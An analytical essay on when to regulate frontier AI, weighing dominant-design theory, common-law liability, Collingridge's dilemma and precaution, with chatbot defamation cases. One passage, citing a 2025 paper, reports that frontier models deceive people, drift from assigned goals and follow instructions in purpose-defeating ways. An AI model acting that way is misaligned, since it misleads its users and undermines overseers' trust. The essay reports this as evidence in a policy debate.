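# Regulating after a dominant design emerges, and whether frontier AI allows waiting

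## Dominant designs and the advice to regulate after they appear

A dominant design is the design, or set of core components, that most producers in an industry adopt and that later products refine rather than replace. Ford's Model T and the Douglas DC-3 airliner are examples. Before one appears, an industry usually goes through an era of ferment, a period after a technical breakthrough when firms sell quite different designs to meet the same need and nobody knows which will win.

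A common piece of policy advice, the waiting rule, builds on this pattern. It holds that governments should let rival designs compete, and set standards and rules only after one has prevailed. Think tanks now offer similar advice for artificial intelligence, including frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Value of Waiting* argues that when a new technology outruns the law, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends that governments apply existing statutes on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI, and gather evidence before they write prescriptive mandates. Waiting for information has no obvious end date, but the theory of dominant designs seems to supply one, the point at which a single design prevails.

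### How a design comes to dominate

William Abernathy of Harvard and James Utterback of MIT developed the theory in a series of articles in the 1970s, including one in *Technology Review* in 1978. Utterback later laid out the model's three phases in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*. In the fluid phase, buyers can't yet say what they want from the product and engineers don't know what will work. Firms are small, their machines are general-purpose, and changing the product costs little. In the transitional phase, users find out what the product is good for, and at least one design sells in large enough numbers to justify investment in making it efficiently. The specific phase begins when a dominant design emerges. Firms then compete mainly on price and buy special-purpose equipment, and the product and production process become so closely linked that even a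 minor change can require other changes in both.

Cars are the familiar example. Between 1905 and 1909 Ford developed and sold five engines, with two to six cylinders, in a factory that worked much like a job shop. The Model T, which Utterback dates to 1909, came out of this work. Within 15 years Ford was making two million engines of that design a year and had changed it only incrementally. The number of American carmakers climbed to 75 in 1923, then 23 left the industry or merged in the next two years. In the theory, a peak and collapse like this marks the arrival of a dominant design. Utterback matches it to the all-steel closed body, which Dodge introduced in 1923 and which 80% of American cars had by 1926.

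The standard example, the car, therefore has two candidate dates, 14 years apart, for when its dominant design emerged. An official told to wait for that design could have made an equally decent case for acting in 1909 or for waiting until the mid-1920s.

Abernathy and Utterback worked from case histories, which Utterback concedes are incomplete. In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design* (1990), Anderson and Tushman tried to be more systematic, following cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. In their version of the theory, a breakthrough sets off an era of ferment, which ends in a single dominant design, and incremental improvement follows until another breakthrough starts the cycle again. In the industries they studied, a single standard generally emerged where patents were not a significant factor.

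They found that the dominant design was always a later version of the original breakthrough. If an agency had written a rule around the first working version, the rule would have described a product that the industry was about to abandon. This is good evidence for waiting, at least where the rule has to specify a design.

The other finding, that dominant designs lagged behind the industry's technical frontier, gives less support to the waiting rule. The DC-3, for example, was the most economical large, fast plane that could fly long distances, but it was not the largest, fastest or longest-range aircraft of its day. According to the 1978 article, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The Evolution of Innovation* (2010), commercial aircraft design then saw no major innovation from 1936 until the jets of the 1950s, though small refinements cut operating costs per passenger-mile by a further 50%.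 A regulator who waits for a dominant design learns what most producers will sell, but not necessarily what the most capable product can do. If the danger comes from products at the frontier, the regulator may still know little about it.

Anderson and Tushman also found that sales always peaked after the dominant design emerged, and that most technical progress came during eras of ferment. Utterback reports a similar pattern in semiconductors, where eight of the 13 major product innovations between 1950 and 1968 came in the first seven years, when the industry made less than 5% of the period's sales. This helps the case for waiting, since few people own the product while it is changing fastest. It helps only if harm grows with sales, however. (The 1978 article credits minor improvements with more than half of the eventual *economic* gain in established industries such as steel and light bulbs.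 There is no real conflict here, because Anderson and Tushman were measuring technical performance.)

Anderson and Tushman studied only three industries, two of which make bulk materials. Their results also depend on where one draws an industry's boundary. They treated flat glass as one industry, but if one separates plate glass from sheet glass, float glass was arguably the dominant design, contrary to their reading.

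The boundary problem also exists within products. In 2006 Johann Peter Murmann and Koen Frenken proposed treating a product as a nested hierarchy of systems, subsystems and components, each of which can go through its own cycle, so one layer can settle while another is still changing. The most important layers to settle are the core components, meaning the ones that many other parts and functions depend on. This explains the two dates for the car. The petrol engine beat its rivals early, after which carmakers worked through cylinder layouts, fuel delivery and materials, and the closed steel body came later still. Utterback notes that even in the mature industry, body plants changed their output continuously, while engine plants changed only occasionally and then all at once. Whether a design has settled therefore depends on the layer, and a safety rule may concern a layer that settled long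 ago or one that is still changing.

### From practice to standard to law

In the United States, something like the waiting rule is also just how safety requirements tend to come about. O’Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, describe a rough sequence of four steps:

1. Safety experts in an industry, in loose and informal networks, develop best practices and converge on them.
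2. Private standard-setting organizations turn some of these practices into written standards, through a consensus process with balanced representation and a right of appeal.
3. If the government regulates, it can incorporate a suitable standard into law, often simply by pointing to it.
4. International bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization try to harmonize the standards across countries.

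Legislation comes third, after practitioners converge on an approach and standards bodies write it down, and its content is drawn from those earlier steps. Without that convergence, standards bodies have little to write down and the government has no standard to cite. The Reason Foundation's *Should Automated Vehicle Regulations Precede Technical Standardization* applies this logic to self-driving cars. Private standards and test procedures for them are largely still under development, and the paper holds that they might be ready for adoption by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, only after they are published.

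O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung make the mostly empirical claim that privately developed standards are a main source of mandatory safety measures, and the legally preferred one in the US. They do not claim that this is the best way to regulate. They see real advantages, including that a private body can update a standard faster than a government can update a regulation. But industry employees fill many of the seats, which raises the risk of capture. The process is slow, though less slow than most government processes, and it favours uniformity over experiment. Private bodies are not accountable to voters, and a copy of a standard often costs hundreds of dollars. A commenter under the post, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, added that standards spread practices well from the leading firms to everyone else, but that it is hard to use them to influence the leaders. This limitation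 fits with Anderson and Tushman's finding about the frontier.

The sequence can also run the other way, as it commonly does in the European Union. The legislature passes requirements in general terms, and European standards organizations then work out the technical details. A government can therefore oblige firms to meet a safety requirement well before anyone settles how they should meet it. Engineers can also agree on safety practices, such as how to test a product or who must be told about an accident, while the products themselves still differ.

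### Compatibility standards and safety standards

The word "standard" can mean a compatibility standard or a safety standard. A compatibility standard, such as a mobile phone standard, is a specification that lets products work together. A safety standard, such as a boiler code, is meant to prevent harm to users or third parties. O'Keefe and colleagues limit their argument to safety standards and say that perhaps most standards have other aims, such as interoperability.

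The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set a colour television standard in 1950 that became a well-known cautionary tale about regulating early. It chose a mechanical system that had done better in its tests, but existing black-and-white sets could receive colour broadcasts only from the rival electronic system. The commission rescinded the standard a few years later. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Leave Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication to Innovators, Not Regulators* uses the episode to argue against a federal mandate for radios that let cars exchange data.

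This lesson may apply only partly to safety. A compatibility standard is useful because everyone uses the same one. An early mandate can pick the wrong standard, while delay usually means some years of products that don't work together. Buyers experience that problem themselves, so producers have a reason to fix it. A badly designed boiler can also hurt bystanders, who had no say in the purchase. Producers and buyers may converge on a design because it is cheap and convenient, as airlines did on the DC-3, and their convergence is then weak evidence that the design is safe for anyone else.

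Compatibility and safety standards also differ in what they must specify. A compatibility standard must usually choose among designs, since that is its purpose. A safety standard sometimes must too, but it can often specify a result instead, such as the pressure a boiler has to withstand, and leave the design open. Some rules are both kinds of standard. A rule about radios in cars is one example, because the radios need a common protocol to prevent crashes. The colour television precedent is somewhat persuasive for such rules, but less so for pure safety rules.

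### The five premises of the waiting rule

As an argument about safety regulation, the waiting rule rests on five premises:

1. A design will settle.
2. Officials can tell when it has.
3. Harm before then is bearable and reversible.
4. Firms can still change the design's safety properties afterwards at acceptable cost.
5. Rules written earlier would probably be wrong and hard to undo.

Regulators will wait indefinitely if no dominant design emerges or if they can't tell when one has. Waiting does too much damage if the technology causes severe harm in the meantime or if the design would be too expensive to fix later. It has little benefit if early rules would be roughly right or easy to revise.

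The evidence on whether a dominant design will emerge is mixed. In *The Emergence of Dominant Designs* (2006), Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy compiled case histories of 63 office products and consumer durables to model whether and how soon a dominant design emerges. They found that a dominant design is more likely when innovators have weak protection against imitators, research spending is high, the product is less radical, and network effects are weak, meaning that a product's value to one user depends little on how many others use it. An official waiting for a dominant design in a very radical product with strong network effects may therefore never see one.

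Recognizing the moment is also hard because the usual tests rely on hindsight. *Dominant Design Prediction with Phylogenetic Networks* (2024) counts a technology as dominant when more than half of the new products in a given year contain it. The paper aims to identify such technologies in the year they first appear, but it has to define its early "dominant products" as those containing a technology that later becomes dominant. Utterback cites George White's more hopeful argument, from 1978, that dominant designs can be recognized early. White's signs include lifting a basic technical constraint without imposing strict new ones, and making innovations elsewhere in the product more valuable. An engineer could use these signs, but an agency might not be able to defend them in court as the trigger for a regulation.

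Research on the cycle covers designs, firms, prices and sales rather than injuries, so it provides little evidence about harm during the wait. Support for this premise has to come from evidence about the particular technology.

The premise about later changes is the hardest to reconcile with the theory behind the rule. In Utterback's model, production is rigid and change is expensive in the specific phase, which is when officials following the rule would finally act. This is half of what is known in technology policy as the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easy to change when its effects are unknown and hard to change once they are known. In the worst case, change becomes so difficult that a design persists even if people know a better one, which is called lock-in. Murmann and Frenken's hierarchy suggests a way to narrow the problem. A safety property that depends on a peripheral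 part may stay easy to change for decades, while one that depends on a core component may not.

The last premise makes two claims. The literature gives much more support to the first, that early rules would probably be wrong. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) points out that when regulators first become aware of a technology, the information they need to answer potentially decisive questions does not yet exist. Gervais, in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, argues that the risk of regulatory failure rises in proportion to how unformed the technology is. In a speech quoted in The Daily Economy's *Regulating Yesterday's Market*, Gail Slater, speaking as head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that broad early rules limit the direction of innovation across a whole industry.

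The argument for waiting also depends on wrong rules being hard to undo, and none of this shows that they are. The International Center for Law & Economics defends delay by appealing to option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known, and it describes the costs of regulating AI early as irreversible. But if an agency can easily withdraw a bad rule, adopting it preserves most of that option value. For example, the FCC's mistaken colour television standard lasted only a few years.

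## The case for waiting

The fullest recent case for waiting, Dickinson and Frazier's *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), starts from the claim that bad rules are hard to undo. Dickinson and Frazier, both American legal scholars writing mainly about Congress and the state legislatures, argue that lawmakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long. They want lawmakers to wait until experience has shown what the problem is, rather than until a dominant design emerges, and they think courts can handle most harms from AI with existing law. Their position is more radical than the waiting rule because under it the time for a new statute may never come.

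### Sticky statutes

On this account, even badly designed statutes are hard to change because people organize around them. Firms adapt their business models, and the people who do the compliance work become a constituency for keeping the law as it is. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, cites a Deloitte survey which found that the US government had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. These figures are consistent with the argument but don't prove it, because agencies also leave rules alone when they work.

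Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, gives a clearer case. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to stop hackers, and in 1996 extended it to practically any machine on the internet. Until the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, prosecutors could argue that an employee who broke company policy by checking personal email at work had committed a federal offence. This is an odd example for Dickinson, who recommends general laws over detailed ones, because the Act did its damage through wording that was so general.

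A bad rule can also spread beyond the place that adopted it. If a market as large as California or the European Union adopts a rule, firms may follow it everywhere rather than make two versions of a product. Dickinson and Frazier point to California's flammability rule for furniture, which in effect became a national standard and spread potentially toxic flame retardants across the country. AI products cross borders even more easily than furniture. And once everyone follows the same rule, it's harder to notice that the rule is bad, because there is nowhere without it to compare against.

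Dickinson and Frazier also worry that legislators may require audits, disclosures and technical assessments without funding agency staff who can evaluate them. That would create paperwork and the appearance of oversight without improving anyone's understanding of the technology. They compare this to the environmental impact statements that US law requires for many federal projects. An average statement may cost $250,000 to $2 million, yet the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found little information on the costs and benefits of the analyses. The same office reported in 2025 that the government had a severe shortage of staff with AI expertise. This is a good objection to many AI bills, but it supports hiring experts at least as strongly as it supports waiting.

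An agency without its own experts tends to borrow them from the industry. Dickinson expects large AI firms to use this reliance to present their internal practices as the standard, knowing that smaller rivals will struggle to comply. But Skladany warns in *Adaptive AI Laws* that waiting too long also risks regulatory capture, because by then the technology may have produced a new group of billionaires ready to capture whatever rules come next.

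### What courts would do instead

Dickinson and Frazier's alternative is the common law, general principles that judges have built up case by case. Under negligence law, people who fail to take reasonable care must pay for the harm they cause. Under product liability law, manufacturers are liable for defects in a product's design or manufacture and for inadequate warnings. Defamation law covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. None of these depends on a particular technology. The manufacturer is liable if a design flaw causes a self-driving car to crash, and the driver is liable if the crash happened because he or she carelessly misused a semi-autonomous car.

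Dickinson admits that some AI accidents won't sort so neatly. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The cause could be a coding choice, poor training data or an interaction between subsystems that nobody foresaw, and the injured person may have no way to prove which. He lists several things a court could do:

- It could leave the loss where it falls and let insurance cover it.
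- It could apply strict liability, which makes the producer pay without proof of fault.
- It could apply *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine for accidents that ordinarily happen only through carelessness. The court presumes carelessness, and the defendant has to show otherwise.
- It could adopt the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's test, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AI systems doing the same task.

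This flexibility has some precedent. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated on their own, a federal court let the claims go forward in 2013 even though the plaintiffs' expert couldn't identify the responsible software bug with certainty.

Dickinson doesn't choose among these options and says several could work, but they divide the costs differently. The victim or the victim's insurer pays under the first, while the developer pays under strict liability. A company building such a system today can't be sure which one a court will apply, so relying on existing law leaves much undecided.

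The proposal reflects a general attitude that Thierer, a policy analyst, named permissionless innovation. In Dickinson's version, a new technology is lawful by default, without innovators having to prove its safety in advance, and the law responds when the technology demonstrably causes harm. Dickinson and Frazier claim three advantages for leaving that response to courts: judges can apply a standard such as reasonable care to facts that no legislator foresaw, litigation brings out information about what went wrong, and courts are less exposed to political pressure than legislatures.

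### A chatbot's false accusation

Defamation by chatbot is a favourite example in the case for waiting, and judges have now ruled on it. In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The summary falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that his suit was apparently the first to allege that a chatbot had produced defamatory content.

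There was no obvious reason why existing defamation law couldn't handle falsehoods generated by AI. Dickinson explains that defamation requires someone to publish a false and damaging statement with some degree of fault, whether or not a human composed the words. Long before, a Georgia court had allowed liability for a phone book misprint that changed a repair shop's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear". On this view, an AI company is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if it learns of the falsehood and keeps publishing it.

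Walters lost in May 2025. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, sets out the judge's reasons, any one of which would have been enough:

- **No defamatory meaning.** Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. A reasonable reader in that position would not have taken it as fact.
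- **No fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a product known to make such errors, but the judge replied that this would amount to strict liability.
- **No damages.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

The court therefore decided the case easily, but it may not have learned much. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not try to rebut this. So the judge heard only one side on the technical question a regulator would most want answered, which is how much a developer can reasonably do to prevent false statements.

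Goldman, who thought the suit was terrible, says it offers only limited insight into when AI companies might be liable. He also sees a problem with measuring care by industry practice, because OpenAI more or less sets that practice. The common law has a way to address this. By 1905, according to a treatise Dickinson cites, courts hearing elevator cases treated industry custom as relevant to due care but not as the only test of it. But a judge can reject custom as the standard only if a plaintiff brings evidence that it is too lax.

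The effect of disclaimers is also unsettled. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits not knowing whether a story is true but tells it anyway. The ruling leaves open what would happen if a more trusting reader believed the story and acted on it.

A second case is still at an early stage. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google to proceed over its Bard chatbot, which allegedly produced false accusations of sexual assault. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge found ordinary defamation precedents sufficient for now and left the novel issues for later. This supports Dickinson and Frazier's claim that existing law can handle such disputes. Google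 has since replaced Bard with Gemini. Starbuck also sued Meta over a false statement by its chatbot but dropped the case, so no judge will rule on it.

In these suits, the common law looks like a flexible but haphazard way to gather information. How much a court learns depends on who happens to sue, how well they argue, and whether they settle or give up.

### Why faster change might justify a longer wait

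People who want AI laws soon often cite the pacing problem, the growing gap between what technology can do and what the law covers. In The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute reverses this argument, using the idea of a real option from finance. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Likewise, a regulator who defers a decision on a rule can still adopt it later.

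The argument for waiting has some force when a technology changes quickly, because early rules go out of date sooner and regulators learn more from each month of delay. But such a technology can also do more harm in a month, so rapid change alone doesn't settle whether they should wait.

Rinehart is willing to wait partly because he thinks AI is already heavily regulated. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to it. He also cites a Justice Department win against Meta over bias in housing advertisements and a Federal Trade Commission settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over algorithmic unfairness.

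The real-options argument is in tension with another that Dickinson makes. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that no legislature could ever collect the knowledge needed for detailed rules, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it has never been put into words. He notes that after at least a century of interest in the question, we still don't know whether moderate drinking is good for us. But the option to wait is valuable only if officials expect to learn something. If they can never get the knowledge they need, that is an argument against technology-specific rules at any date.

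Leicht's *A Moving Target* makes the argument closest to the waiting rule. It was written in July 2025, just after the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which its drafters first aimed mainly at deployed systems. When general-purpose models arrived, the drafters added late provisions for them, including obligations before release and a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the computation used to train a model. Those provisions also fitted badly once developers began to gain capability by spending more computation while a model was answering, and to release models in small steps. Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to write comprehensive rules, or even to decide whether they should apply to models, systems or companies.

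Leicht looks for early signs that a technical approach will last and finds none that he trusts, so he does not conclude that governments can safely wait for more certainty. Chip ownership does not reveal what the next approach will be, because chips are too general-purpose, and developers sometimes disclose a breakthrough only once it is in a product. Effects on jobs, growth or safety are easier to observe, but they may appear only after a sudden jump in capability, when it is already too late. If he is right, a regulator that waits for a dominant design could still miss the moment to act.

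### Harms that courts handle badly

These authors all want some governance of AI and favour enforcing existing law. The Dispatch would also have legislators fill gaps in consumer protection and anti-discrimination statutes. Leicht opposes a moratorium but supports whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and third-party evaluations. Dickinson and Frazier accept federal law where conduct crosses state lines, if it is narrow, backed by evidence and temporary.

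The common-law argument for waiting is weakest where harm is very large or thinly spread. A court acts only after someone has been harmed, and it needs a plaintiff who can show who caused the harm. If an AI product costs ten million people two dollars each, hardly any of them will sue alone. Existing law partly addresses this by letting victims bring class actions and letting the Federal Trade Commission act against unfair or deceptive practices.

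Liability works less well for catastrophic harm. The threat of damages normally gives a firm a reason to be careful before anyone gets hurt, but a firm can't pay more than it owns, so beyond some point a worse disaster doesn't increase the threat. Compensation also does little for people who have died. Leicht adds that liability law works better for ordinary products than for AI agents, which act so independently that it is hard to divide responsibility for what they do.

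Dickinson and Frazier anticipate many of these objections. They reply that the common law has long dealt with complex and inscrutable systems, including industrial machinery, pharmaceuticals and aviation, by adjusting what plaintiffs must prove. They also argue that the slowness of courts can be a virtue when the alternative is to lock in a mistake. When truly novel, systemic risks emerge, they would add targeted statutes that expire unless legislators renew them.

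The historical part of this reply is not very convincing. American courts hear cases about drugs and aircraft, but federal agencies must also approve new drugs and certify new aircraft designs before companies can sell them. These industries are evidence that courts can work alongside advance regulation, but we can learn little from them about how courts would manage without it.

Dickinson and Frazier make a real concession by offering temporary statutes as a fallback for the most dangerous risks. But they predict that the United States probably won't get such statutes, because elections reward visible action over patiently revising laws.

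Thierer concedes more, even though he coined "permissionless innovation". He writes that precautionary limits are most justifiable when the alleged harms are, among other things, highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and that existential risks need more immediate regulatory attention than other concerns. Dickinson's later rule, that restrictions should follow demonstrated harm, has no such exception. Dickinson and Frazier take a middle position in their joint essay, allowing a statute once a systemic risk has emerged, but they do not say what evidence, short of a first disaster, would show that one had.

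## The case for acting before the design settles

Dickinson and Frazier fear that bad laws are hard to undo. People who want early rules have the same fear about technologies. They usually cite the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is easy to change only while its effects are unknown. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol or the effects on social life. By the time Collingridge was writing, the effects were obvious, but change was slow and expensive.

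People learn a technology's effects late because those effects depend on how it is used. Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this. Standard decision theory involves listing the possible outcomes, giving each a probability and choosing the option with the best expected result. Collingridge argued that nobody can complete the list early in a technology's life, so the probabilities are no help.

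Control is lost because technologies adjust to and come to depend on one another, until changing one means changing many. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe other causes he identified, which they say those who cite him tend to neglect. Competition between firms or countries can lead everyone to optimize one approach and stop exploring alternatives. Experts with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism. And some technologies, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle, come in large, expensive units with long lead times, so mistakes are slow and costly to fix.

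Collingridge expected predictions to fail, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct rather than concluding that governments should regulate early on the basis of predictions. A decision is easy to correct if a mistake would come to light quickly, do little damage in the meantime and cost little to fix. In practice, this means keeping several technical options alive, preferring low fixed costs, and choosing many small units over a few large ones even at some loss of efficiency. The test counts against technologies that are hard to withdraw, and it can also apply to laws, where it counts against statutes that are hard to repeal.

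Both sides of the timing debate cite Collingridge. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) uses his dilemma to defend early regulation and the EU's AI Act. The sceptic Thierer reads it as an implicit call to control technologies preemptively in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). He complains that scholars who make such calls rarely offer a detailed blueprint, and he expects society to "muddle through" as it has before. But Collingridge himself recommended something close to muddling through. According to Genus and Stirling, he drew heavily on Charles Lindblom, whose 1959 article on "muddling through" defended making policy in small steps.

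Croy finds a gap in Collingridge's advice to keep technology flexible. Flexibility costs money, and one can't decide how much to spend on it without some idea of what might go wrong. Someone in 1908 who couldn't foresee air pollution from cars couldn't have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. Croy answers that people know something, but not everything, about the consequences of most technologies. The electric car was fairly new in 1990, for example, but people could forecast its consequences much better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908. If Croy is right, the strength of the case for acting early depends on how good the partial knowledge is at the time.

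### A race between regulators and industry

Entrenchment can also be political. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, describes regulation as a race between officials who are learning what rule is best and an industry that is gaining the power to block it. The argument has four steps:

1. At first nobody knows the best rule. If officials did know it, they could simply impose it while the industry was weak.
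2. Officials learn mainly by watching people use the technology, because laboratory tests reveal little about its effects on society. They therefore learn faster when the industry grows faster.
3. Growth also gives the industry political power. How much depends on how many voters work in the industry or for its suppliers, how much the public likes it, how much money it can give, and where its voters live.
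4. The industry uses this power to stop or reshape rules that it dislikes.

Officials may therefore discover the right rule only after losing the power to adopt it. Callander's chapter has no formal model, so it doesn't establish whether officials or the industry would win, or how soon. On these assumptions, slowing the industry would not necessarily help, because officials would learn more slowly too. The outcome depends on how much officials learn relative to how much power the industry gains.

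Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry as a warning because it became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. The AI industry has far more money to draw on. Lawfare calculates that the capital spending Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 would rank as the world's 25th largest economy if it were a country's GDP. Lawfare uses the comparison to argue that while judges deliberate over AI cases, businesses build the technology into their operations, and the growing stakes can influence the outcome. If so, leaving AI to the courts, as Dickinson and Frazier recommend, doesn't avoid the problem.

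The race also complicates the waiting rule. Callander expects the firms that gain political power first to lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach. Later entrants anticipate this and stay close to that approach rather than try something new. An industry could then converge on whatever design came first, and a regulator waiting for a dominant design would take this as the signal to act.

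An industry's power may delay a rule rather than prevent it. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviews about 40 years of environmental and safety regulation. Advocates of controls often lost the first round or two, but their prospects improved over time as the harm grew more obvious and engineers showed that the controls were affordable. Americans, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up. But Parson notes that late controls count as a success only if the damage in the meantime is gradual and reversible.

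Callander's two remedies are also milder than the talk of a race might suggest, and neither requires officials to know yet what a safe AI system looks like. The first is to give an independent agency authority over AI in advance, which is closer to building capacity than to prescribing safety measures, though Callander concedes that the industry might capture the agency. The second is to keep the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts with many jobs and a popular message, so that no firm has all three sources of political power.

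### Acting without being sure

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, reject the advice to wait until the problems are clear. They compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up, and they argue that not acting is itself a decision that shapes society. But they are also uneasy about confident regulators, and were bothered by how sure both sides were in the dispute over the AI Act. When they wrote in February 2026, the European Commission had announced that it would revise the Act before it was fully in force. Civil society groups that had fought for the Act feared losing its protections, while the Trump administration had pressed for looser rules.

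Their reason is that nobody has settled what AI rules should protect people from. AI systems can be biased and can make things up, but so can human advisers, and these may not be the most important problems. In the early days of steam trains, they write, authorities worried mainly that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels.

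They want governments to act, but to treat both the goals and the tools of regulation as tentative and revise them as evidence comes in. They argue that people who see only a choice between bad rules and dangerous inaction assume there is one chance to regulate. They admit that revision is difficult in practice, because consensus is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to persist even when new evidence counts against them.

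Dickinson and Frazier say much the same about American statutes and conclude that legislators should usually hold back. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser conclude that governments should rebuild their rule-making to incorporate what they learn, but don't name a specific rule for legislatures to adopt in the meantime.

### Precaution and its limits

The precautionary principle has many versions. Thierer describes a strict one, which few technologies could satisfy because it bars developers from proceeding until they prove that an innovation will do no harm.

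The argument from catastrophic harm requires much less. Parson argues that when governments understand a risk poorly and serious harm could occur while they wait to learn more, they should be more willing to adopt controls before they know exactly which ones they want, and accept that some will be too strict. They must then be able to tighten, loosen or redirect those controls as they learn. The reasoning is that an overly strict rule forfeits some benefits until someone relaxes it, while nobody can reverse a large enough catastrophe, which makes allowing one the worst mistake by Collingridge's test.

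*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that inaction on frontier AI now would be extremely harmful if the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, which it treats as uncertain. This is reasonable, but a small chance of an enormous harm could justify almost any restriction, and the argument doesn't help a legislator choose one. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who warned that fear can lead the law in "unfortunate and even dangerous directions".

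Nuclear power shows both the benefits and the harms of precaution. Engineers couldn't calculate a reactor's risks precisely, so they built in several layers of protection, and Parson judges the resulting safety record a remarkable success. But precaution can also mean not building reactors, and that leads to deaths if it keeps coal plants running. Parson cites estimates that Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will eventually cause about 4,000 cancer deaths, while pollution from US coal plants killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

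Another objection is that restricting one country's developers may not reduce global risk. If foreign rivals carry on, the same dangerous system may appear somewhat later in a country with weaker rules, and the cautious country will have given up business and influence for nothing. Chesterman (2026) acknowledges in *Architecture Without an Architect* that acting too quickly can drive innovation to more permissive places, as when the United States fell behind in stem cell research after a 2001 moratorium.

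*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) replies that this objection misunderstands the risk. Frontier models already deceive people, drift from their assigned goals, and follow instructions literally in ways that defeat their purpose. Researchers struggle to fix these failures even with full access to the models. A country's own systems can therefore harm it whatever its rivals do, and domestic rules can reduce at least that part of the danger. This is the most convincing part of the reply because it doesn't depend on other countries cooperating.

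The paper also argues that countries which regulate early gain a lasting advantage, citing the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI safety, and the government safety institutes that followed. Later events have weakened that example. Chesterman notes that within two years Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its name.

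Dickinson and Frazier unintentionally supply a better answer when they complain that one large market's rules spread abroad. If they are right, a single large jurisdiction can influence developers elsewhere. A rule about products sold in the European Union, for instance, applies to any foreign company that wants European customers. It does not apply to a laboratory that works only for its own government, and it has little effect on a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. The objection is therefore stronger against limits on what domestic companies may develop than against conditions on what anyone may sell.

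Governments can also make the problem worse. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that because states define national security so broadly and care so much about relative advantage, measures such as export controls distort what countries can learn from one another's regulation. Early national rules could add to this distortion if their main purpose is to beat a rival.

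### Knowing what to require

Even if delay is dangerous, the case for acting early succeeds only if officials already know of a requirement worth imposing.

Sometimes people know enough to object to a technology before it is entrenched, as was the case for a while with leaded petrol. Collingridge's example includes lead in petrol among the problems that nobody could have foreseen in 1908. But the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that there had been a clear warning by the time the United States chose leaded petrol as its main fuel in 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious diseases, and that conditions would worsen gradually.

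It is easy in hindsight to tell the right warnings from the wrong ones, such as the fear that train passengers would suffocate. Parson suggests that officials could judge a warning at the time by whether they understand how the harm would occur. Lead, for example, was a known poison, and only its use in fuel was new. In Parson's review, governments handled such risks well even when the technology was new. They had much more trouble when the mechanism of harm was newly discovered, as when chemists found in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer.

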